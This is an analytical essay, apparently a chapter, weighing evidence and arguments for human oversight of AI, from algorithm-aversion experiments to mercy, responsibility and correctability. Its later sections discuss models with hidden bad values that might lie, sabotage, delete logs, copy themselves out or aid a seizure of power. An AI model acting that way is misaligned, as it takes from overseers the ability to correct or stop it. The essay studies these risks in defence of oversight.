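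A randomised experiment gives better evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. They averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without the assistant, and the gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. People who oversee programming agents need a similar skill. However, the experiment covered only a single short session.

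Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions in the middle of a changing plan. This difference is a good reason to expect the adjustment to be harder, but it is not evidence that skills will keep declining. Their strongest claim, that overseeing itself erodes the overseer's skills, goes beyond these studies, which measured people who used AI to do a task. None of the studies followed people supervising agents for months and tested along the way whether they caught planted errors.

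The loss may therefore mainly affect staff who join after the tool is introduced. Allegheny's hotline workers could offset a faulty score because their office knew how to screen calls without one. New staff who have only ever adjusted the tool's scores may have no independent judgement to check them against.

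## Surveys and experiments on why people want a human to decide

A person appealing a refusal of benefits might want a human to decide because they expect a human to make fewer mistakes or to notice what is unusual about their case. They may also hope for sympathy, want a chance to argue, or want to know whom to hold responsible. A more accurate tool could satisfy claimants who care only about the right result, but it would not satisfy those who want somebody to answer for the decision.

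*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers, reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept an AI system when a human takes part. The evidence about their reasons is less clear, partly because the experiments put participants in different positions. Some decide whether to use a machine's advice, others choose their own medical care, and others judge a procedure that affects somebody else.

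### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people stop trusting a statistical model once they see it make mistakes. In the main task, participants played a university admissions officer and used application data to predict how well real business students had done. The model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Before the scored round, some participants made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers, some saw how the model did on 15 students, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

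The model was the better choice for every group. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions. But people who had seen how the model performed chose it less often than people who had not. Seeing a human's larger mistakes did not put people off the human in the same way. The same pattern appeared when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

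Participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83 percent of them, across the five studies, saw it do better. Among those who saw it do better, the drop in choosing the model was still clear in three of the four experiments that tested for it. In the fourth, the drop could have been due to chance.

Participants who had seen the model's errors were less confident in it, which explains part of the result. But most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. In four of the five studies, the human alternative was the participant's own predictions, so some people may have wanted to make their own. In the remaining study, participants chose between the model and a stranger's predictions. Those who had seen the model's errors were again less likely to choose it, although more people chose the model overall.

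### How much control people want

In a follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let some participants change the model's forecasts. The task was to predict the percentile of high school students on a maths test, which is their position from 0 to 100 among all students. The researchers told everyone that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose between their own forecasts and the model's:

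| What participants could change if they chose the model | Chose the model, experiment 1 | Chose the model, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

Groups that could make changes also produced more accurate forecasts, because more of their members relied on the model. In a third experiment, people who had adjusted its forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to believe the model was better than they were.

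Changing a forecast by two percentiles can't reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles by much. If people had wanted control mainly to correct the model's mistakes, the size of the change they were allowed to make should have mattered to them, but it made no detectable difference. People who could change forecasts by up to two percentiles changed them by an average of 1.33, so they didn't use all the control they had.

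Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them, so people want some control over human forecasts as well as machine ones. This may help explain why professionals accept an AI tool more readily when they have the final say. It is less helpful for explaining the views of the people those professionals decide about, since a claimant gains no control when a referee can change a ruling.

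### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise their answer. They measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice was always 163 pounds. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses.

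| What participants estimated | Average weight on advice labelled as an algorithm's | Average weight on advice labelled as other people's |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's position in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How one person would rate another as a romantic partner | 0.38 | 0.26 |

At these averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 pounds after advice from the algorithm but only to 149 after advice from other people. Logg and colleagues described the experiment on romantic attraction to 119 researchers, many of whom studied judgement. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would trust people more than the algorithm.

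The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because participants in the experiments on algorithm appreciation had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the earlier studies, too, people who knew nothing about the model's record either preferred it or had no clear preference. But seeing errors may not always put people off. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it make mistakes.

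Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, and 88 percent of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, while 66 percent chose it over their own estimate. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore overconfidence, which would make people reject good human advice as well.

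Professionals may be especially prone to this. In another experiment, 70 people who worked in American national security gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who received the algorithm's advice. A referee who often overrides an AI tool may likewise seldom take advice from anyone.

Algorithm appreciation does not show that claimants would prefer a tool to a referee. The human advisers in these experiments were mostly anonymous participants, not doctors or judges, and a wrong estimate hurt nobody. The "algorithm" was also much simpler than current AI systems. In the closest recent evidence, experiments by Jones and colleagues, people agreed more with AI advisers than with human ones but trusted the AI less once they learned it had been wrong, which fits both sets of findings.

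### Attention to what is unusual about a person

People's preferences may differ when the decision is about them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use medical care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. The researchers attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances.

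Longoni and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a human provider's decision, and when participants were choosing for somebody else. The result about choosing for somebody else suggests that officials who buy a system for use on other people could underestimate how much those people will mind.

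The strength of the resistance depends on what people know about accuracy. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed three of the experiments, which covered skin cancer screening, a possible emergency and implanting a pacemaker. Participants had rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI. When they knew that the AI had a better record than the human, their average ratings were between 4.64 and 5.97. They therefore preferred the AI, but less strongly than they preferred a better human to a worse human.

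In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal. On this reading, the two sides largely agree that patients dislike receiving care from a machine but that a clear advantage in accuracy can make up for it. Real patients can seldom compare a doctor's record with an AI's, so the dislike may have more influence in practice than it had in these three experiments.

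Some patients may also prefer doctors because they wrongly believe they can follow a doctor's reasoning. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people resist medical AI partly because they find it hard to understand, and partly because they overestimate how well they understand how doctors decide.

### Thinking and feeling

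Many people object more strongly to a machine making a decision when the decision is moral. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked participants whether a human driver or a computer program should make life-and-death decisions on the road. On a scale of acceptability from 1 to 5, the human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. Bigman and Gray found similar objections to machines that decide on parole, medical treatment and military action.

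Participants thought it less appropriate for a machine to decide even when the researchers told them the decision had turned out well, so fear of bad results does not fully explain their objection. Bigman and Gray propose that people expect a moral decision-maker to have a complete mind, with both agency (the capacity to think and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel). Participants tended to think machines lacked both, and these beliefs statistically accounted for part of their objection.

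This statistical link can't show that the beliefs cause the objection. Someone who already dislikes machines deciding on parole might rate a machine's mind lower because of that. Bigman and Gray therefore also tried to change the beliefs. Describing a machine as more capable of feeling did not reduce the aversion. Describing it as more expert did, but only when the researchers made its advantage over people very obvious. Limiting the machine to advice, with a human making the final decision, also reduced the aversion.

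So the evidence that people want a decision-maker who can feel is weaker than the evidence that they want a competent one. Participants may not have believed that a machine could feel, which would make the experiment an unfair test. But *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) had a similar result. People judged machines more like humans when they saw more agency in them, but not when they saw more feeling. That study measured how people judge what a machine has done, not whether they want it to decide.

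### A hearing and reasons

Courts and public offices have to consider whether the people they deal with think a procedure is fair. Experiments on whether people find algorithmic or human decisions fairer give different results in different settings. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, describes a study in which people considered an algorithm fairer than humans for university admissions, and other studies that found no difference. People generally considered human decisions fairer for tasks that seemed to need human skills, and for decisions with serious consequences in health and justice.

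One reason to prefer a human judge is that a human can listen. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia compared the benefit of being heard with the benefit of having a human decide. On a seven-point scale of fairness, human judges scored an average of 4.4 and AI judges slightly below 4, according to Innovation Origins. An AI procedure with a hearing and an understandable decision scored as well as a human procedure with neither.

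People therefore value a hearing and an understandable decision in their own right, and the two together made up for the lack of a human judge. But a court that can offer both with an AI judge can usually offer both with a human judge, and people would then probably favor the human court again.

In *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2026) asked 4,250 participants to judge three kinds of public decision. These participants also considered a decision fairer when it came with reasons, whether a human or a machine had made it. An office that wants claimants to accept its rulings could therefore benefit from explaining them better, with or without a referee.

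### How little human review is enough

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of human review. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration, in which a private judge settles a dispute. Each participant read a randomly assigned version in which the decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who saw an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final authority. In the two versions with a human, the researchers also varied whether the judge reviewed the case thoroughly or only briefly, according to Hermstrüwer's (2026) seminar summary.

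Participants considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human alone. Adding a human reviewer removed this gap, even when the review was minimal. If people mainly wanted someone to study the individual case, a brief glance should have satisfied them less than a thorough review. The result fits better with a wish to have a person in charge whom others can hold responsible. But participants may have assumed that a judge would spot any serious mistake at a glance. The experiments cannot separate the effects of authority, responsibility and possible sympathy, because a human reviewer brings all three at once.

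Human review closed the gap between human and AI courts completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Perhaps a human judge reassures people less if they have reason to distrust human judges. Such distrust can be reasonable, since judges in Kentucky ignored a bail tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. This pattern is less certain than the main result. Hermstrüwer's summary compares Black with White participants without mentioning politics, and an earlier one in the Dutch law journal NJB reports that the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones.

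Earlier research suggested that the amount of human involvement does matter. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, described four procedures for policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees, ranging from a human deciding alone to a human who could not overturn the algorithm. Langenbach reports in *How Does the Computerization of Decision Making Affect Perceptions of Fairness?* that people considered it fairest when a human worked with an algorithm and remained highly involved. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because even the brief reviewer in the court experiments could reject the recommendation, while the least involved official in the earlier study could not. People may care much more about whether the human can reject a recommendation than about how thoroughly the human reviews it. The systematic review also mentions a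 study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Suppose a benefits office gives each referee thirty seconds to sign a draft ruling. If claimants react as the participants did, they will judge the procedure about as fair as one with a careful referee, and the office will face little pressure to allow more time. The tool's mistakes would still reach claimants, who might be less likely to appeal because they believe a person has checked the ruling.

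In-Mind describes the same danger in a hospital, where patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor could neither explain nor change it. People's judgments of fairness are therefore a poor guide to what protects them. Experiments with planted errors show that reviewers often miss an AI's mistakes, and people who read a short description of a court cannot tell whether its judge would catch such mistakes.

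### Slowness and inconsistency

These studies provide almost no evidence that people value human slowness or inconsistency for its own sake. The court experiments came closest to testing slowness by comparing brief and thorough review, and participants judged the hybrid procedure little or no better when the review was thorough.

People who want individual attention want different cases to be treated differently, not variation for its own sake. A patient who fears that a machine will overlook a rare allergy wants the doctor to respond to the allergy, but has no reason to welcome a diagnosis that depends on the doctor's mood. In-Mind also cites research suggesting that people think a human is easier to persuade. That is a reason to value a decision-maker who can change their mind, but only in response to what the person says.

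One older theory does give inconsistency a role. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1986 that people reject formulas because a formula is certain to make some errors, while they believe a human could get everything right. Dietvorst and colleagues used this idea to design their follow-up. If Einhorn was right, people prefer the less predictable forecaster because they hope for a perfect forecast, and this preference makes them less accurate. Researchers could test whether people want inconsistency itself by offering them two human judges who are equally accurate and equally willing to listen, and telling them that only one would give the same ruling on the same file a week later.

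## Arguments that human limits, or something else, justify oversight

Few people ask for a slow or moody decision-maker, but slowness and feeling might protect them anyway, as a speed limit protects drivers who resent it. Some legal scholars and philosophers defend these traits for the good they do. Others defend oversight on grounds that would hold even if people judged badly. (The case for inconsistency, as the mathematical models showed, is mostly a case for independent second opinions.)

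One way to sort these arguments is to ask whether the people affected would be just as well off if a machine had the same useful trait, such as a waiting period as long as a referee's or the same average leniency. If they would, the argument supports the delay or the leniency, and a human is only one way of providing it. The argument supports a human overseer if something of value would still be missing.

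### Slowness

The case for slowness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some wrong decisions do serious harm that is hard to undo.
2. The longer such a decision takes, the better the chance that somebody notices the mistake and stops it.
3. A human reviewer makes decisions take longer.
4. So human review prevents some serious harm simply by being slow.

Slowness also limits how many people a mistake reaches. Suppose Nevada's benefits tool applied the wrong statute and nobody noticed for a week. At five minutes a ruling, it could produce 2,016 rulings in that time if it ran day and night and no referee had to sign them. A referee who made the same mistake and issued four rulings a day would produce 20 in a working week.

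*Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects cases in which engineers deliberately slow a system down. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled cable. This delays orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), which reduces the advantage of traders who profit from being slightly faster than everyone else. Some phones also lock after wrong passcodes, and the wait reaches 15 minutes at the seventh guess and an hour at the ninth. This barely inconveniences an owner who mistypes the passcode a few times, but it stops a thief who needs thousands of guesses.

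Ohm and Frankle suggest that regulators could impose such delays too. A four-minute wait on facial recognition would stop a stalker from identifying a passing stranger, but people could still use the software to sort their photographs. If four minutes proved too short, regulators could require eight hours.

But engineers built all these delays into machines, so the examples are evidence for delay but not for human reviewers. A programmed delay can be better than a referee's because someone can set its length to suit the risk. A referee's speed depends on the workload and the file, and nobody chose it as a safeguard.

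A defender of human slowness might reply that a machine's operator can switch off its delay. Ohm and Frankle see an advantage in hardware here, because a coil of cable is harder to alter than a line of code and outsiders can check that it is there. Human slowness lacks this protection, since a manager can cut the time for each file from half an hour to half a minute.

The protection can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Ohm and Frankle draw on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who observed that much everyday privacy comes from physical barriers such as walls and is lost when technology bypasses them. Slow administration may have protected people in the same accidental way. If an office used to catch mistakes during the weeks a ruling took, it will have to deliberately set aside that time once a tool does the work in minutes.

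Whether a delay is worth having depends on what it costs. It pays if:

e × q × H > c

Here *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *q* is the chance that somebody catches a wrong one during the delay, *H* is the harm it would otherwise do, and *c* is the average cost of waiting. Suppose an office wrongly stops payments to 5 percent of the people on a list, a week's notice lets people catch 40 percent of those mistakes, and a wrong stop does $20,000 of harm on average because some people lose their homes. The notice is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × $20,000 = $400 per decision, so the office should give it if waiting costs less than that.

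If the file just sits in a queue, *q* is close to zero and the delay does harm without any benefit. The effect of a week's wait also depends on the decision, because it protects someone who is about to lose a payment but hurts someone who is waiting for a first one.

Some work cannot wait for a human. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that nobody is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading, and Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* adds that the speed and scale of many autonomous systems leave no time to challenge them. La Rosa and Beretta (2025), in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, favour building pauses into AI advice to make people think, but warn that forced waits can be counterproductive in urgent work such as some clinical care. Too many pauses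 also frustrate people, who may learn to click past them.

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person whose hesitation may have prevented a disaster. In September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

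Petrov was not slow, though. He thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. These are broken-leg reasons, facts that the warning system did not take into account. A machine programmed to wait for radar confirmation would have done as well that night, although its designers would have had to foresee the need. His case therefore supports having a knowledgeable person, with enough time to think, between a warning and a missile launch, but it can't show how often such people get it right. Petrov was never certain, and a different officer might have passed the warning on.

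### Mercy

Arguments from feeling concern punishment above all. The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez gave one in a lecture that UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved, and legal rules can't fully explain it. Machines might therefore make legal decisions more consistent or even more just, and still find mercy much harder. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, go further and call mercy "impossible, even in principle, to automate". One way to set out the reasoning is:

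1. A humane legal system sometimes spares people a punishment they deserve.
2. No rule can settle when to do this, because anyone who met the rule's conditions would be entitled to the milder punishment and would not need mercy.
3. A machine can only follow rules.
4. So a person must be able to soften what a machine decides.

Suppose a court's judges used to halve about one prison sentence in twenty out of mercy, and the court now programs a sentencing tool to halve one in twenty at random. Prisoners as a group would serve about as much time as before. The tool would be as lenient as the judges, but hardly anyone would call it merciful, because mercy is a response to a particular person. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he couldn't bring himself to shoot an enemy soldier who was running while holding up his trousers. If Orwell's rifle had failed to fire instead, the soldier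 would have been spared without anyone showing him mercy.

How much this matters depends on what punishment is for. If a sentence expresses a community's attitude to an offender, it matters whether anyone in the community considered the offender as a person, though a prisoner who only wants to be released may not care.

The weakest premise is that machines can only follow rules. Wood and Rebera rely on a similar one. They accept that it may sometimes be appropriate to hand oversight to a second machine that never gets tired or distracted. But they hold that people respond to situations in ways no rulebook can capture, and that if these abilities could be turned into code, developers would probably have done it already. This doesn't follow, because developers train AI systems on examples when they can't write down the rules. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute disputes a similar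 claim about soldiers who must decide whether a white van is a threat. The soldiers go by cues such as the van's movements, the time of day and how far its behaviour departs from local habits, and a machine could record many of these.

An AI system trained on thousands of merciful court sentences might show mercy in much the same cases as a merciful judge. It would still lack the feeling that may make the act merciful. This argument for human oversight therefore holds only for people who value that feeling apart from its results.

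### Judges who could be in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an argument that depends less on what machines can do:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to the same kind of judgement.
2. A human judge or juror could one day be the defendant, but a machine could not.
3. So people should keep making some judgements even if machines would make them better.

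They call this role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury, in which ordinary citizens judge someone whose place they might have been in. As a science-fiction case, they suggest that robot judges would be acceptable once there are robot defendants. The idea also fits Nevada's referees because, unlike an AI tool, they can lose their jobs and have to claim unemployment benefits.

A more lenient machine would not meet Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection, which concerns who is judging. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a legal system with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, if the aim is to keep judges from imposing punishments they would never accept for themselves, elected lawmakers who could face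 the same punishments might set the limits. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that citizens judged by a machine are no longer governing themselves, however restrained the machine is. Better data on accuracy would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether self-rule has value beyond its effects.

Even if the argument succeeds, it requires a person to really judge the case, which oversight alone does not guarantee. A referee who signs a finished draft after thirty seconds could be treated the same way as the claimant, but has hardly judged the case.

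The most serious difficulty for both arguments is that feelings also make people harsh, as when the mid-Atlantic bail judges grew stricter with unrelated defendants after a violent arrest. A judge may also sympathize with one defendant but be indifferent to the next, or dislike them.

A legal system can allow mercy without allowing extra harshness by letting reviewers shorten the sentence that a tool proposes but never lengthen it, just as a pardon can lessen a punishment but not increase it. Favouritism would remain, because judges might still be selective about whose sentences they shortened, as Kentucky's bail judges were with lenient recommendations.

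### Refusing illegitimate orders

Feeling may also protect people from their rulers. Someone who tries to seize power illegally needs soldiers, officials and employees to cooperate, and some of them may refuse out of pity, shame or principle. If AI systems do the work instead, these people can't block the attempt by refusing. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave, describes this danger.

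Anthropic's answer is to train Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure of power requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. If the training works, an AI could take over this part of the human role.

AI models that refuse illegal orders would still be a less secure check than human officials in one respect, because copies of the same model may all respond alike. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 officials, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and all respond alike with a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is 90 percent. Real officials influence one another, and a single refusal may not stop the order, so the first figure greatly overstates the protection they provide. But whoever controls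 an AI model's training could also remove its tendency to refuse from every copy at once, which no ruler can do to an army.

This is a reason to keep many people in armies, police forces and ministries, where a few might try to take control of the state, but it has little bearing on who should check a mammogram. Feelings also don't always lead people to do the right thing, since fear and anger have led many soldiers to carry out orders they should have refused.

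### Responsibility and the moral crumple zone

The argument from responsibility does not require the overseer to be more accurate than the machine:

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, a person should answer for it by explaining it, accepting any blame and helping to put it right.
2. A machine cannot answer for a decision in this way.
3. A person with real power over the decision can.
4. So such a person should oversee the machine.

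A machine can supply part of this, since it can produce an explanation and the law can make its owner pay compensation whoever was at fault. A person still has to accept the decision as theirs, but they need not review each case. The head of Nevada's employment department could answer for every ruling the tool makes, as ministers answer for the work of officials they have never met. The argument therefore shows that somebody must be in charge, but requiring a referee to read every file needs a further reason. One such reason is that a claimant may deserve an explanation from someone who knows the case.

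The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the best-known objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system and its makers by taking the blame for failures the operator had little control over. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

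The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her in 2018 while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and investigators criticised the company for doing too little to keep drivers attentive. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, since watching the road was the job. But Uber had given one person a long, dull monitoring task, which people do badly, and had removed a safeguard that did not depend on attention.

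*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reports a similar concern about medicine, where both clinicians and patients might take the blame for failures of an AI system they could not understand. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many failures come from technical design choices outside the overseer's control, so the law should assign responsibility according to what each arrangement allowed the overseer to do.

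Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, doubts that oversight can be defended in general terms. He finds it hard to show that oversight improves performance, preserves human agency or places responsibility properly. Laws create different kinds of overseer: a final decision-maker, a system operator, or what he calls a "supply chain input". Nevada's referee seems to be a final decision-maker and the Uber driver a system operator. People who rate training data are probably closest to the third kind. Goldenfein argues that organisations use these arrangements to manage efficiency and liability, so a person's signature can make a decision accountable and also shift blame away from the organisation that designed the process.

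The argument from responsibility survives Elish's objection, but only for people who have real power over the decision. A referee who has half an hour for a case, access to the file and a manager who accepts overrides can fairly answer for the ruling. If the referee gets only thirty seconds per file, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that limit.

### Correcting AI systems whose values nobody can verify

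A different reason for oversight applies to AI systems that may pursue the wrong goals. Developers cannot yet reliably check what a model has learned to value, so a model might behave well in tests and still have harmful aims. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and still presented as current in the autumn, gives a detailed version of this argument:

1. Training is imperfect, so any given model may have harmful values or mistaken beliefs, perhaps without being aware of it.
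2. People cannot yet verify whether a model's values and abilities are good enough for it to act without human checks.
3. If the values are good, accepting correction costs little. If they are bad, it may prevent a catastrophe.
4. So for now, people should keep the power to correct, retrain or stop AI models, and models should not undermine it.

The third premise compares four cases:

| | The model accepts correction | The model resists correction |
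|---|---|---|
| Good values | People sometimes stop something worthwhile, a small loss | Things may go well, but only by luck |
| Bad values | People can avert the disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

Anthropic allows Claude to object, and to decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would. But Claude should not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape in order to prevent people from stopping or retraining it. This duty applies only to legitimate control, so Claude would not owe it to a thief who had stolen the model.

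People can provide this safeguard even if they are worse than the model at nearly every task. Let *p* be the chance that a model has seriously bad values, *s* the chance that people notice the resulting failure and stop it in time, *L* the harm that this prevents, and *k* the cost of human control over a model that turns out to be trustworthy. Keeping control is worthwhile if:

p × s × L > (1 − p) × k

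If *p* is 1 percent and people would catch only 30 percent of such failures, *L* has to be more than 330 times *k*. That is easy to believe for a failure that could kill many people or permanently remove human control. But nobody knows *p* or *L*, and a large enough guess for *L* could justify almost any restriction.

In this calculation, overseers need to recognise serious failures and have a stop order that works, but they don't need to check each of the AI's decisions. A person who forecasts less well than an AI would make the results worse by correcting its every forecast. That person could still leave the forecasts alone and notice if the system began to delete its own logs or copy itself to an outside computer.

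Human limits still reduce *s*. A failure that unfolds in seconds will be over before a person understands it, and a person who has watched a reliable system for months may have stopped paying attention. Passi and Singh distinguish three practices in overseeing AI agents: auditing finished work, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. Slowness is tolerable in auditing, as long as people can still undo the damage, but not in monitoring or steering. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that overseers can also lose their skills, because the AI now does the work that kept them in practice.

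AI monitors could do the correcting instead of people. They can read far more than people and never get bored, so they could raise *s* a great deal. But if nobody can verify the first model's values, the same is true of the monitor's, and two models trained in similar ways may share a flaw. A human therefore has to hold the final power to stop both, at least until there is a better way to check them. Human values may be bad too, but people have long experience of judging one another's intentions, and laws and elections limit what any one person can do.

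The people in control may themselves be dangerous, however. Anthropic acknowledges that an AI that always submitted to its developers would be only as safe as they are. It also accepts that it may be restricting a model that deserves more freedom, and says it will give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. The argument is therefore meant to be temporary. It would no longer hold if researchers learned to verify a model's values, although the arguments from responsibility and role-reversibility still would.

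### Which decisions the arguments cover

The same argument can be strong for one decision and irrelevant to another:

| Decision | Delay | Mercy and role-reversibility | Responsibility | Correctability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending someone's benefits | Useful if the person can object before payments stop | Some role-reversibility, but little room for mercy where the law fixes who qualifies | Strong | Mainly the power to withdraw a faulty tool |
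| Sentencing an offender | Useful before the sentence starts, but harmful to someone held in jail meanwhile | Strongest here | Strong | Mainly the power to withdraw a faulty tool |
| Stopping a factory robot | Harmful | Irrelevant | Belongs mostly to the designer and employer if there is no time to react | An automatic stop may work better than a person |
| Reading a mammogram | Useful only if someone takes a second look | Irrelevant | Strong, if the doctor can examine the image properly | Mainly the power to withdraw a faulty tool |
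| Letting an AI agent run a company's computer systems | Useful before steps that nobody can undo | Irrelevant | Belongs mostly to those who chose its powers | Strongest here |

Only the column on mercy and role-reversibility depends on a capacity for feeling or on human vulnerability, and it matters mainly in courts. Delay is useful in several rows, but a programmed pause could provide it in each. The remaining columns require a person in authority, who would often do the job better if they were faster and had steadier attention.

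### Committing in advance to follow AI advice

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that in some situations people should give up the power to override. The argument of Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, is:

1. Oversight of AI advice works only if people are good at knowing when to depart from it.
2. People mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the advice just when it would help them most.
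3. So people who know they have this weakness should commit in advance to follow the AI.
4. If they don't, others may make the commitment for them.

Himmelreich compares the commitment to that of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. An invented example shows how the mistake does its damage. Suppose a doctor and an AI are both right on 95 percent of easy cases. On hard cases, the AI is right 80 percent of the time and the doctor 50 percent. Out of 100 cases, 60 are easy and 40 are hard:

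- If the doctor recognises every hard case and follows the AI on it, 57 + 32 = 89 answers are right.
- If the doctor mistakes half of the hard cases for easy ones and decides those alone, 57 + 16 + 10 = 83 are right.
- If the doctor always follows the AI, 89 are right.

The commitment saves six answers even if the doctor doesn't know which cases are hard. It would do more harm than good only if the power to override corrected more than six other cases, for example because the doctor knew decisive facts that the AI lacked, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. On tasks where such facts are rare, Himmelreich has a strong case. His recommendation fits the bail judges whose overrides mostly increased misconduct.

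The heart-sound trial shows the danger of committing to follow an AI. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, but participants were still right 58 percent of the time. Anyone who had committed to following it would have been wrong on all ten. Odysseus knew where the Sirens were and told his crew to untie him once the ship had passed them. A commitment to follow an AI needs similar limits, such as covering only the types of patient on whom the hospital has tested it and setting a date to test it again.

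*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a way to combine deference with control. People follow the AI by default, but they reconsider at set points and step in when evidence emerges that it is mistaken or working outside its domain. Such evidence is a better reason to override the AI than a feeling that the case is easy. But people still have to recognise the evidence, which most participants in the heart-sound trial failed to do. A hospital that automatically compared the AI's answers with later diagnoses would depend less on any one person's alertness.

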